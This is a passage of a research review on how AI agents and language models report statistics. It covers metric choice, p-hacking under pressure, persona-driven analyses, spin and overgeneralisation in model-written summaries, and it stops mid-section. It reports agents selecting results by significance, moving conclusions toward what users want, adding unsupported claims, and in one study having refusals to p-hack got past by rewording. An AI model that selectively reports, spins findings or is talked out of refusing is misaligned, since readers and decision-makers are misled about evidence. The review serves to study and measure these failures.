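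For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five attempts that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. They then reversed the test ranking, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. A scoring step that ignored test scores would have picked the same attempts as before.

| Attempt picked, in 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, inverted |
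|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the attempt with the highest test score about half the time, even though that attempt was the worst of the five by every other measure. Agent Laboratory also shifted toward that attempt, but less, possibly because it scores each attempt separately, while The AI Scientist v2 receives all five together and can compare their test scores.

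The inverted data were unnatural, because validation and test scores should roughly agree when both sets contain thousands of strings. A careful analyst who saw them give opposite results would suspect a fault in the data. The experiment also tests the developers' decision to show the test scores to the scoring step as much as it tests a model. It still shows how a report can end up with an inflated number even if the model that writes it has no preference.

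### The gain from reporting the best of several

Choosing a metric by its position in a list is arbitrary, but it doesn't inflate results on average, because the order has nothing to do with the scores. Choosing the highest score does inflate them. Suppose a method has no effect, and an analyst measures it with k metrics that have independent, normally distributed errors and the same standard error. The best of the k figures is below x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)ᵏ when x is in standard errors. Differentiating gives the density of the best figure, and its average is

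E(best of k) = ∫ x · kφ(x)Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal curve. For k = 2 the integral equals 1/√π, about 0.56. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) gives values of 1.163 for k = 5 and 1.539 for k = 10. The normal curve isn't essential to the basic point: *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several independent noisy scores from any one distribution overstates the typical score on average.

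| Metrics to choose from | Average inflation, independent errors | Average inflation, errors correlated at 0.9 | Chance that the best figure passes 1.96 standard errors, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 0.18 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.37 | 11.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 22.4% |

Suppose a company tests a new system on ten separate kinds of case, and the true error rate is 4% under both the old and new systems. With about 770 cases of each kind per system, the standard error of the difference is 1 percentage point. On average, the best of the ten comparisons will show errors down by about 1.5 points, which a report could present as "errors cut by more than a third".

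Choosing the best of several metrics inflates the reported figure less when their errors are positively correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error can be split into a part that all the metrics share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every figure equally, so only the separate parts affect the choice, and the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives a general bound that contains the same factor and does not assume normality. For k metrics with equal standard errors and a common correlation, the bound is (k − 1)√((1 − ρ)/k) standard errors. For ten metrics correlated at 0.9 that is 0.9 standard errors, so the inflation could be larger than the 0.49 in the table but no larger than 0.9.

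SWA and CWA score the same predictions on the same strings, so their errors are normally very highly correlated. Picking the higher score would therefore gain almost nothing. The 3-to-5-point gaps in Luo and colleagues' experiment came from the reversed labels.

### What newer agents choose

Luo and colleagues mostly used each system's default models. Anthropic was retiring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that writes code in The AI Scientist v2, so they had to replace it with OpenAI's o3-mini. The models in the study are far behind those researchers use in late 2026. Two systems are also too few to give a rate for research agents in general, especially when they behaved so differently. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh called the study "a very modest question" and the start of a long-term project.

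Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave current models a wider choice. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and self-rated health, each measured after six and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the details of the regression, and had to supply one "compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant effect (p of 0.05 or less) in 54% of datasets with Claude Opus 5.5, 74% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% with GPT-6.1-Sol and 98% with GPT-6-Luna.

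An agent that always picked the most significant of 18 independent outcomes would find a significant one in 60% of datasets (1 − 0.95¹⁸), and in fewer if the outcomes were related. The two GPT models must therefore have searched over more than outcomes. The false findings came from choosing an analysis after seeing the data, not from flaws in the analyses themselves. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data with no effect, they came out significant only 4% to 6% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

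Another test by Gunsilius and colleagues comes closer to isolating the choice of metric. It used data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. An analyst can measure employment there in four main ways, such as total headcount or full-time equivalents without managers. They ran GPT-6-Luna on about 3,000 random samples of the restaurants and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". The model chose each measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result than when another measure did. It also had a default measure, full-time equivalents without managers, which it used 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a more significant result.

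Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not select in this way. In its run on the full data, it declined to lead with the most striking of about 30 results because that would overstate the evidence. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of runs, so it might have been reproducing a known answer, but the result held when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data. However, the same model reported a false finding in 74% of the employment simulations.

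These agents chose by statistical significance, which is selective reporting or p-hacking. Both requests also gave them a reason to do this by asking for something compelling, whereas Luo and colleagues just asked for results on the metrics. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the opposite behaviour in two case studies where no human authors steered the conclusions. The agents in those studies began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of the 11 people asked had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking.

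A model can also choose the wrong quantity for reasons unrelated to flattery. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gave six models risk-prediction problems and checked whether they predicted the quantity each problem called for. With no hint, one model predicted the right quantity in 29 of 30 runs, and the other five did so in four or fewer. When the prompt supplied some context, two of those five rose to 28. All six usually gave accurate descriptions of what they had done. An unhelpful statistic in a model's report may therefore result from the model simply failing to consider what the number is for, and better instructions may fix that.

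### Relative against absolute figures

None of these experiments asked a model to choose between a relative change and an absolute difference. The closest published test seems to be *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, all available in mid-2024, with questions about breast and prostate cancer screening. The vaguest version of one question asked about the "advantage" of screening, a better one asked for a probability, and the best asked for an absolute effect. Each model answered each of the 36 prompts 20 times, and raters scored the 2,160 answers on criteria that included giving numbers for both benefits and harms.

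Better questions produced much better answers, but ChatGPT and Gemini still scored less than half the available points on the best questions. When 300 members of the public wrote their own prompts, those given no advice on what to ask got answers that scored 13% to 17% of the maximum. Rebitschek and colleagues report total scores, so their results don't show how often a model gave only a relative reduction, or whether it treated benefits and harms differently. A low score can also mean the answer had no numbers.

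More recent work on how models communicate risk has looked at other choices. For example, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tests nine models on the words they use for likelihood and uncertainty. The evidence so far doesn't show whether current models prefer relative figures, or whether they do so only when the news is good.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would take little work. It needs some results with a large relative change and a small absolute difference, and others with a small relative change and a large absolute difference. The second kind is hard to get from rates, because a rate's relative change is a bigger number than its absolute change, but easy to get from counts. For example, a fall from 400,000 errors a year to 398,000 is only 0.5%, but it is also 2,000 fewer errors.

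Each improvement then needs a matching harm. A fall from 4 errors to 2 is matched with a rise from 4 to 6, because both are 50% changes. Swapping the old and new values would not work, because a rise from 2 to 4 is a 100% increase. The table shows what three kinds of writer would put in the headline.

| Errors per year, old system to new | Habit of relative figures | Taste for striking figures | Flattery |
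|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | Down 50% | Down 50% | Down 50% |
| 4 to 6 | Up 50% | Up 50% | Two more |
| 400,000 to 398,000 | Down 0.5% | 2,000 fewer | 2,000 fewer |
| 400,000 to 402,000 | Up 0.5% | 2,000 more | Up 0.5% |

Only the flattering model switches to a different measure when the result is a harm instead of an improvement. This switch is called mismatched framing. The middle column matters because a model might have learned from news stories to lead with the most dramatic number, good or bad. In an experiment that used only improvements, that habit would look like flattery.

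Let R₁ to R₄ be the share of reports whose headline gives only the relative change, for the four rows in order. A score for flattery is then

F = ½[(R₁ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃)].

F is 1 for a perfect flatterer and 0 for the other two writers. It is also 0 for a model that always gives the absolute difference or always gives both, and negative for one that plays up harms. The corresponding score for drama, S = ½[(R₁ − R₃) + (R₂ − R₄)], is 1 for the writer in the middle column and 0 for the others.

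The standard error of F is largest when each R is near one half, where it is 0.5/√n with n independent reports per row. In that case, detecting a true F of 0.1 with 80% probability at the usual 5% level requires about 200 reports per row, or 800 for each model. With ten per row, as in Luo and colleagues' conditions, the experiment would reliably detect F only if it were about 0.44 or larger. The reports should come from many datasets, because repeated runs on one dataset mostly show how the model handles that dataset.

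The data should include both measures, already calculated, so that the model doesn't choose one just because it is easier to compute. The order of the measures should vary, since Agent Laboratory is sensitive to order. The request should be neutral, with any pressure to impress added as a separate condition. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) similarly compares the conclusions models reach on slanted medical questions with those they reach on a baseline version. Human analysts should write some of the reports too, since the model may simply do what people do.

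The request should also state what an error costs. At $50 each, the two avoided errors in the first row are worth $100 a year, and the 2,000 extra errors in the last row cost $100,000. The absolute difference is then the figure that matters for the decision in every row. "Down 50%" makes the first result look better than it is, and "up 0.5%" does the same for the last. In the third row, "2,000 fewer" is both the impressive figure and the right one to report. A model that always leads with the absolute difference will therefore seem to be choosing the flattering figure in that row, and only its behaviour in the other rows can show that it isn't.

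## Experiments in which the request favours one answer

People who ask for an analysis often reveal which answer they hope for. Several research teams have given language models the same data many times and changed only that hint, which ranged from a stated belief to an explicit instruction to find support. Any systematic difference between the reports must therefore come from the request. The model can fit different specifications (full sets of choices about data, variables and statistical model), or it can select or describe the same results differently after the analysis.

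### Pressure for a significant result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, a 2026 working paper, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, reanalyse the data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. The researchers wrote eight prompts, combining two framings of the research with four levels of pressure, and ran 640 sessions, an average of ten for each combination of paper, prompt and agent.

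Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that two agents' estimates were stable under ordinary prompts and remained stable when the user asked for significant results. Both agents refused direct requests to manipulate the analysis, calling this scientific misconduct. Some rewording of the request got past the refusals, however, and the agents then changed the analysis itself, searching through specifications and reporting inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open.

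The agents in Gunsilius and colleagues' employment simulation showed much less restraint. This may be partly because they could choose which outcome to analyse, whereas an agent reanalysing a published paper already has a question to answer.

### A stated belief

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a belief but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent received a persona, a short paragraph paraphrasing one side of a real scientific dispute, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The disputes concerned immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents per persona each fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, and could see the earlier results. Each agent then chose one of its 100 models to report.

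On immigration, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share, and the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The agents' personas differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. In z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors), the gap was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. The agents' gap can therefore be correctly reported as almost three quarters of the human gap or as nine times the human gap, depending on the measure.

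Opposing personas also produced a gap on each of the other three questions. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, a 0.8-point gap remained, which can only have come from the agents' choices.

Both the analysis and the selection of results differed by persona. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. The gap then widened with each round, and again when the agents chose what to report. For example, two agents found essentially the same negative association. The one with the anti-immigration persona took it as evidence that immigration lowers welfare support, while the one with the pro-immigration persona attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. Agents with the pro-immigration persona also used immigration flows (new arrivals) more, which tended to give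 positive estimates, and stocks (all immigrants living in a country) less, which tended to give negative ones.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran a similar experiment on the same question and found that a stated belief had almost no effect on the agents' estimates. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt and 20 times each with a prompt describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The belief changed which specifications the agents used, but the average estimate went only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents.

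The two results may be compatible. The final selection widened the gap for Miao and colleagues, but Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which leaves that step out. They also compared one belief with a neutral prompt instead of the opposite belief, which should produce a smaller difference. Their agents did not have to go through the ten rounds of revision during which Miao and colleagues' personas diverged.

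### An instruction to find support

Alizadeh and colleagues also used a much blunter prompt, instructing the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs per condition the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
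| Select results that fit | 18 | 5 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but its estimates changed far less. The share of its statistical models with a significant effect in the hypothesised direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Claude Code could do this because its runs already contained supporting results. A neutral run fitted 53 models on average, of which about ten were significant in the hypothesised direction, two were significant in the other direction and 41 were inconclusive. In half of the neutral runs, Claude Code's conclusion cited a rule set in advance, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be negative and significant, compared with only two of the 20 runs under the blunt prompt. Claude Code rarely relaxed a rule openly, although in one run it called a result with p = 0.10 supportive.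 Most of the shift came from runs in which it had set no rule.

Codex's verdicts barely changed. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the instruction did not influence its choice of specifications, citing a fall from 15.8% to 5.0% in the share of its statistical models with a significant positive effect. But a positive effect contradicts the hypothesis, so the fall is in the direction the prompt favoured. With 20 runs per condition, it could also be due to chance.

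Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much such instructions can change conclusions across different subjects. They ran four models nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, covering red cards in football, the effect of AI assistance on programming time, and television news and political views. The prompts fixed the quantity to estimate, so the agents could not choose a more flattering metric. The five personas ranged from one describing the hypothesis as implausible to one encouraging the agent to p-hack.

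Support for the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the sceptical one in the television data, and 66 points higher in the programming data. Most of the shift came from the instruction to search. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Confirmation-seeking agents changed the analysis itself, at least for football and programming, where they tried more specifications and reported lower p-values. They also overclaimed more often in their wording.

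### "I want to show that"

Real requests often fall between a stated belief and an order to p-hack. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, asked 14 models about invented price data for hospitals, some of which had merged. One prompt asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Another read "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and a third said the user wanted to show that they did not.

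Allen and Peterson had built gradual price rises of 8% into cardiology, 10% into maternity and 7% into emergency care, and none into three other departments. The data therefore support several true answers. By the end of the period, mergers had raised prices by about 8.3% in the affected departments and 4.2% across all six. The average increase over all the months after the mergers, including those before the effect had built up, is 1.8% or 2.2%, depending on the method. A writer who wanted to show no increase could truthfully report only oncology, which had no built-in rise.

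Among the models that performed best, the estimates generally moved towards the answer the user wanted. The request to show no increase had an especially strong effect on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were also among the most accurate with the neutral prompt. Allen and Peterson measured this pull as

C = (μ_N − μ_P)/μ_N,

where μ_N is a model's average estimate with the neutral prompt and μ_P its average when the user wants to show no increase. A model that ignores the user's wish has a C of 0, and one whose estimate falls to zero has a C of 1. The same general pattern appeared when Allen and Peterson relabelled the hospitals as shops.

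They conclude that accuracy and stability trade off, and suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. Fourteen models from four companies are weak evidence for a general law, and all of them are old by late-2026 standards.

It is also uncertain how much of the shift happened in the analysis. Some models changed their methods, but Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model found a 2% increase in every run but called it "no effect" in half of them, its average estimate would appear to halve even though every regression was the same.

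### When the results are already computed

Giving a model finished results removes this ambiguity, because the model has no analysis left to change. Balani and Panda did this in their own experiment, which had 480 responses. For each response, the model received one of four fixed summaries of a study and one of four requests. A second model judged each response against the correct interpretation. The table shows the share of responses whose conclusion the judge marked as wrong, with 30 responses in each cell.

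| Results in the summary | Neutral | Be honest | Look for positive signals | Look only for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect explained by response length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Inconclusive, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The request to look for positive signals rarely produced a flattering conclusion. In the small study, it led the model to a wrong conclusion every time, but usually because the model treated an inconclusive result as good evidence of no effect. The judge marked only five of the 480 responses as making a result sound better than it was. The largest distortion of a real effect occurred when the model was looking only for faults and rejected a sound finding.

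Tone shifted more readily than conclusions did. When the large study had found no effect, a request for positive signals changed the tone of 90% of responses without making any of their conclusions wrong. That comes close to spin, but the judge's labels are not entirely consistent. The judge was supposed to label a change "tone only" when the conclusion remained essentially correct, but it gave that label to all 30 fault-finding responses about the real effect and also marked 29 of them as wrong.

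*This Treatment Works, Right?* tested a subtler cue, the way a patient phrases a question. It gave models clinical trial abstracts and 6,614 pairs of questions about the trials' findings. The models reached contradictory conclusions more often when one question had a positive slant and the other a negative one than when both had the same slant. The same-slant pairs served as a baseline because models sometimes contradict themselves even when the slant doesn't change. The models ran no analysis, so the phrasing affected only how they read and described the evidence.

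### How sound analyses make a misleading report

Most of the opposing reports that Miao and colleagues collected had no obvious faults. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the main results include only those. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 reports, three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer and the human majority agreed on 70% of the 40. Chance would produce about the same agreement if the AI reviewer also passed 86% of this sample (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 0.70), so the two kinds of review may not have detected the same faults.

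Even a perfect reviewer could have missed the selection, because reviewers did not see the 99 models the agent left out. They saw a summary of the chosen specification, about as detailed as one in a published paper, and had to say whether it contained a major error. Readers normally take a reported estimate as roughly what a competent analyst would find, but an agent that picks the estimate closest to its assigned belief reports one end of the range. In the immigration data, 71% of the 4,392 specifications that passed AI review gave a negative estimate, so a report of a positive effect could be sound in every detail and still mislead readers about what the data generally show.

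Repeating the study on new data tends to expose a result that was selected because noise made it look favourable, but it would not necessarily expose this kind of selection. A specification that gives a positive result because it measures flows instead of stocks may well give one again on the new data.

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives. If T is the result of a specification drawn at random from those that pass review, and t₀ is the reported result, then

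m = 2 × min[Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)].

This m-value compares a result with those of alternative analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with what the same analysis might give on new data. A result ranked 44th from the top of the 4,392 has an m-value of 2 × 44/4,392, or about 2%.

The measure suggests that selective reporting is common among people too when it is applied to the human teams. Of their statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. However, the m-value depends on which specifications are in the pool, and a pool of this kind can give extra weight to choices that an agent repeats. Alizadeh and colleagues found that 35% of Claude Code's models matched another of its models on every coded choice.

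Bertran and colleagues had a model audit each full transcript, including the code and intermediate results. The auditor rejected 23% of runs with the neutral persona and 57% with the most confirmation-seeking one, often for searching through specifications or overclaiming. Removing those runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

An agent's own account of its search is a poor substitute for the transcript. Gunsilius and colleagues reran GPT-6-Luna on resampled versions of immigration data like those in the persona study. The model explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its reported analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because they had decided which analyses to count after seeing the data.

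### Obedience or bias

One objection to these experiments is that the models did as they were told, and it applies to many of the largest effects. Bertran and colleagues encouraged p-hacking, Alizadeh and colleagues asked for results that fitted the hypothesis, and Balani and Panda told the model to look only for faults. A persona can also be read as a part to play, and an agent given the persona of a partisan researcher plays that part accurately when it analyses data as such a researcher would.

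There is also little evidence that the models themselves prefer impressive results. Results shifted in the direction the request favoured, including when the request was to play an effect down. With neutral prompts, Claude Code and Codex supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% and 15% of runs, close to the 11% of human teams that did so (8 of 72).

The reply is weaker when the user only expressed a wish. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful model could present the findings charitably, add caveats or suggest other analyses without changing its conclusion. That is the right standard for a user who wants to know what happened to prices, but less clearly right for one who wants the best case for one side, as a lawyer might. The request "I want to show" could come from either user. The results from Miao and colleagues' agents are harder to excuse, because their instructions asked for rigorous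 analysis and no particular result.

Following the request also doesn't help a reader who never sees the prompt. A manager who reads in a report that mergers raised prices by 8.3% cannot tell whether the analyst asked the model what happened to prices or asked it for proof of an increase.

An AI can follow such an instruction without hiding the other results. When told to find support for the immigration hypothesis, Claude Code could have presented its most favourable models and added that, of the 53 it fitted, ten supported the hypothesis, two contradicted it and 41 were inconclusive.

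## Tests of model-written summaries of finished studies

A model that summarises a finished study decides only which results to include, how to describe them and how widely to apply them. Most tests of such summaries use medical research and don't hint at which answer the reader wants, so any slant must come from the model, the general instructions or the source.

### Selection in trial summaries

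In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes, using each trial's entry in a public registry. Each model wrote three summaries of every trial, one for doctors, one for patients and one for payers (who decide which treatments to cover), for a total of 1,800. Williams instructed the models to write 150 to 200 words, use no outside information and acknowledge missing data.

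One annotator scored 51 output pairs, presumably summaries matched with their trial records, on six criteria. A score of 3 means fully faithful, 2 a minor issue and 1 a clear violation. If every pair received a whole-number score, the averages limit how many pairs can have received each one:

| Criterion | Average score | Pairs with full marks | Pairs with a clear violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1.55 | 0 to 14 | 23 to 37 |
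| Factual accuracy | 2.29 | 15 to 33 | 0 to 18 |
| Selective reporting | 2.71 | 36 to 43 | 0 to 7 |
| Statistical integrity | 2.73 | 37 to 44 | 0 to 7 |

The average of 2.71 for selective reporting doesn't support Williams's suggestion that the models tended to present results "in a directionally favorable light", since at least 36 of the 51 pairs had not even a minor fault on this criterion. Williams also takes the 2.73 for statistical integrity as a sign that the models generally conveyed statistics correctly, yet the two totals differ by only one point on one pair. The selective reporting criterion penalises emphasis on favourable results, so its average can't show whether other summaries undersold their trials.

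The test was also a weak check of how the models reported harms. They saw seven fields from each registry entry, including the main outcomes and their results, but no separate field for side effects. A model that left a side effect out of its summary may not have been shown it.

Unsupported claims were a much bigger problem. At least 23 pairs had a clear violation, such as a result or explanation that was not in the record. These are fabrications or additions rather than flattering statistics. None of the six criteria requires an absolute difference or a baseline, so a summary that reported only "risk fell by half" might have scored 3 on all of them.

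Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with a small model that estimates whether the record supports or contradicts each sentence. Summaries with more apparent contradictions tended to score higher on selective reporting, with a correlation of about 0.47. Williams concludes that the contradiction measure is sensitive to one-sided reporting. But a high score on that criterion means balanced reporting, so unless the scale was reversed for this calculation, the more balanced summaries tended to have more sentences that seemed to contradict the record.

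Giving the models related research abstracts raised the average support per sentence by 0.0125, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's abstract reports this increase and its p-value (below 0.0001) but omits the baselines, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.25 across the three models. The share of sentences that counted as supported rose by 1.3 percentage points. The annotator scored only the original summaries, so it is unknown whether the added abstracts made the reporting less selective.

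### Broader claims than the source

Models often state a finding more broadly than the study did, even when they add no new facts. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: an unquantified claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, and a recommendation. They counted a text as generalised if any of its conclusions was one of these.

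Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
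| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

With the plain request, the six newer models broadened the original conclusion in 210 of 600 summaries and narrowed it in 18. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals and recommend them for this task. That is fair for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 summaries, twice the number in the originals and one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralised.

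Peters and Chin-Yee also describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised conclusion. The 39 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they grow very fast as the chance nears 100%. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 89% of the summaries, so the summaries were about 4.5 times as likely to generalise, where the maximum possible was five times.

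Peters and Chin-Yee also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles, and compared the results with summaries that experts had written for a medical newsletter. In the abstract, they describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but this too is an odds ratio (4.85). If 20% of the human summaries generalised, for example, about 55% of the models' would, which is 2.7 times the human rate and still a large gap. However, the human writers were specialists writing for doctors, and a university press office might have generalised more.

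Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.9 times as high when the prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies" (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test this. Length may also have contributed, because a longer summary has more chances to include a broad claim. The result concerns one wording and models from early 2025 or before.

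A claim can be broad without being flattering. In one printed example, a summary of a finding about coffee changed "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them, which generalised the absence of an effect. Some other changes are slight, such as "was associated with" becoming "is associated with".

The scope of a claim is also separate from the choice of statistic. "Deaths fell by half among the trial's participants" is properly limited to the trial but omits the baseline rate. "The drug lowers deaths from 2% to 1%" generalises from one trial but gives both rates. Peters and Chin-Yee would count only the second as generalised, though the first is more likely to mislead readers about the size of the benefit.

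Some summaries had both faults. One abstract reported that climate disinformation had "strong detrimental effects" and gave four effect sizes, from 0.14 to 0.33. ChatGPT-4's corresponding sentence said that disinformation "significantly undermines" people's beliefs, without giving any sizes. Another abstract reported that a diabetes drug improved blood sugar over 26 weeks "without an effect on BMI". LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar in young people. These examples show that models sometimes drop effect sizes, time limits and null results, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't count how often.

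### Spin already in the source

If an abstract is flattering, an accurate summary of it will be too. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026) write in *Relative risk reduction is not enough* that researchers commonly report heart and kidney trials in relative terms. A model may therefore repeat a relative figure because the source gives no other. Abstracts can also overstate their papers' findings. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of articles. The model generally rated the discussion as more cautious than the abstract or the conclusion, except in the social sciences and humanities.

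In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 22 models handle spin written by human authors. They used 30 cancer trial abstracts that overstated the treatment's benefit even though the main results were not statistically significant. Researchers had earlier rewritten each abstract without spin, at a similar length and with the treatment names hidden.

On average, the models correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, while some of the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports that a single model was right in 96% of 240 gradings of 60 reference abstracts.

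The models were influenced by spin even when they could recognise it. Yun and colleagues asked each model to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The average rating was 3.38 points higher for the version with spin. Cancer specialists who answered the same question in an earlier study differed by only 0.71 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings rose by 2.50 points even though it detected spin almost perfectly. The shift shrank to 1.14 points when the prompt told the models to check for spin before rating.

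Part of the difference may be reasonable, because the two versions often contain different results. One trial added a second test to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The version with spin gave numbers only for women with mildly abnormal screening results. In that group, the combination correctly identified disease in 14.4%, against 11.4% for colposcopy alone. For women with more serious abnormalities, it described the rates as similar without giving them. The rewritten version gave the rates for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the first version and 3 for the second. Both versions use absolute rates, so a rule requiring them wouldn't have caught this choice of subgroup.

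The difference also does not show which rating was wrong. Some trials compared two active treatments, and a model may have read "not more effective" as "not beneficial". If so, its rating of the neutral version was too low.

To test whether models pass spin on, Yun and colleagues had all 22 models simplify both versions of the abstracts for a reader aged about ten, then had three models rate the simplified texts. The gap in perceived benefit between the two versions hardly changed. It went from 2.50 to 2.47 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the rater, from 3.57 to 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini, and from 4.40 to 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B. By this measure, simplifying the abstracts neither removed the spin nor added to it, although Yun and colleagues consider it an open question whether models amplify spin.

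The choice of raters is a weakness of this test. The size of the gap depended mainly on which model rated the summary, not on which model wrote it, and no members of the public rated the texts. The three printed summaries of abstracts with spin all mention that the treatment failed on a main or overall measure. One, about brain tumours, explains that the treatment made no difference to survival or independence, then ends on the lower risk of tumours returning. A human reader might find that summary reasonably balanced.

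The effect was smaller in a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The models' benefit ratings differed by 1.99 points, and the gap for simplified texts was between 0.80 and 1.70. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions of these abstracts and may have left some of the spin in.

### An agent's account of its own results

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested how Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, turned the results of its own analyses into prose. The data were records of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The agent attempted the analyses behind a published study 18 times and completed 17 of the runs. A clinician checked each narrative against the original paper, judging the narrative's interpretation, clinical implications and coverage of the main findings.

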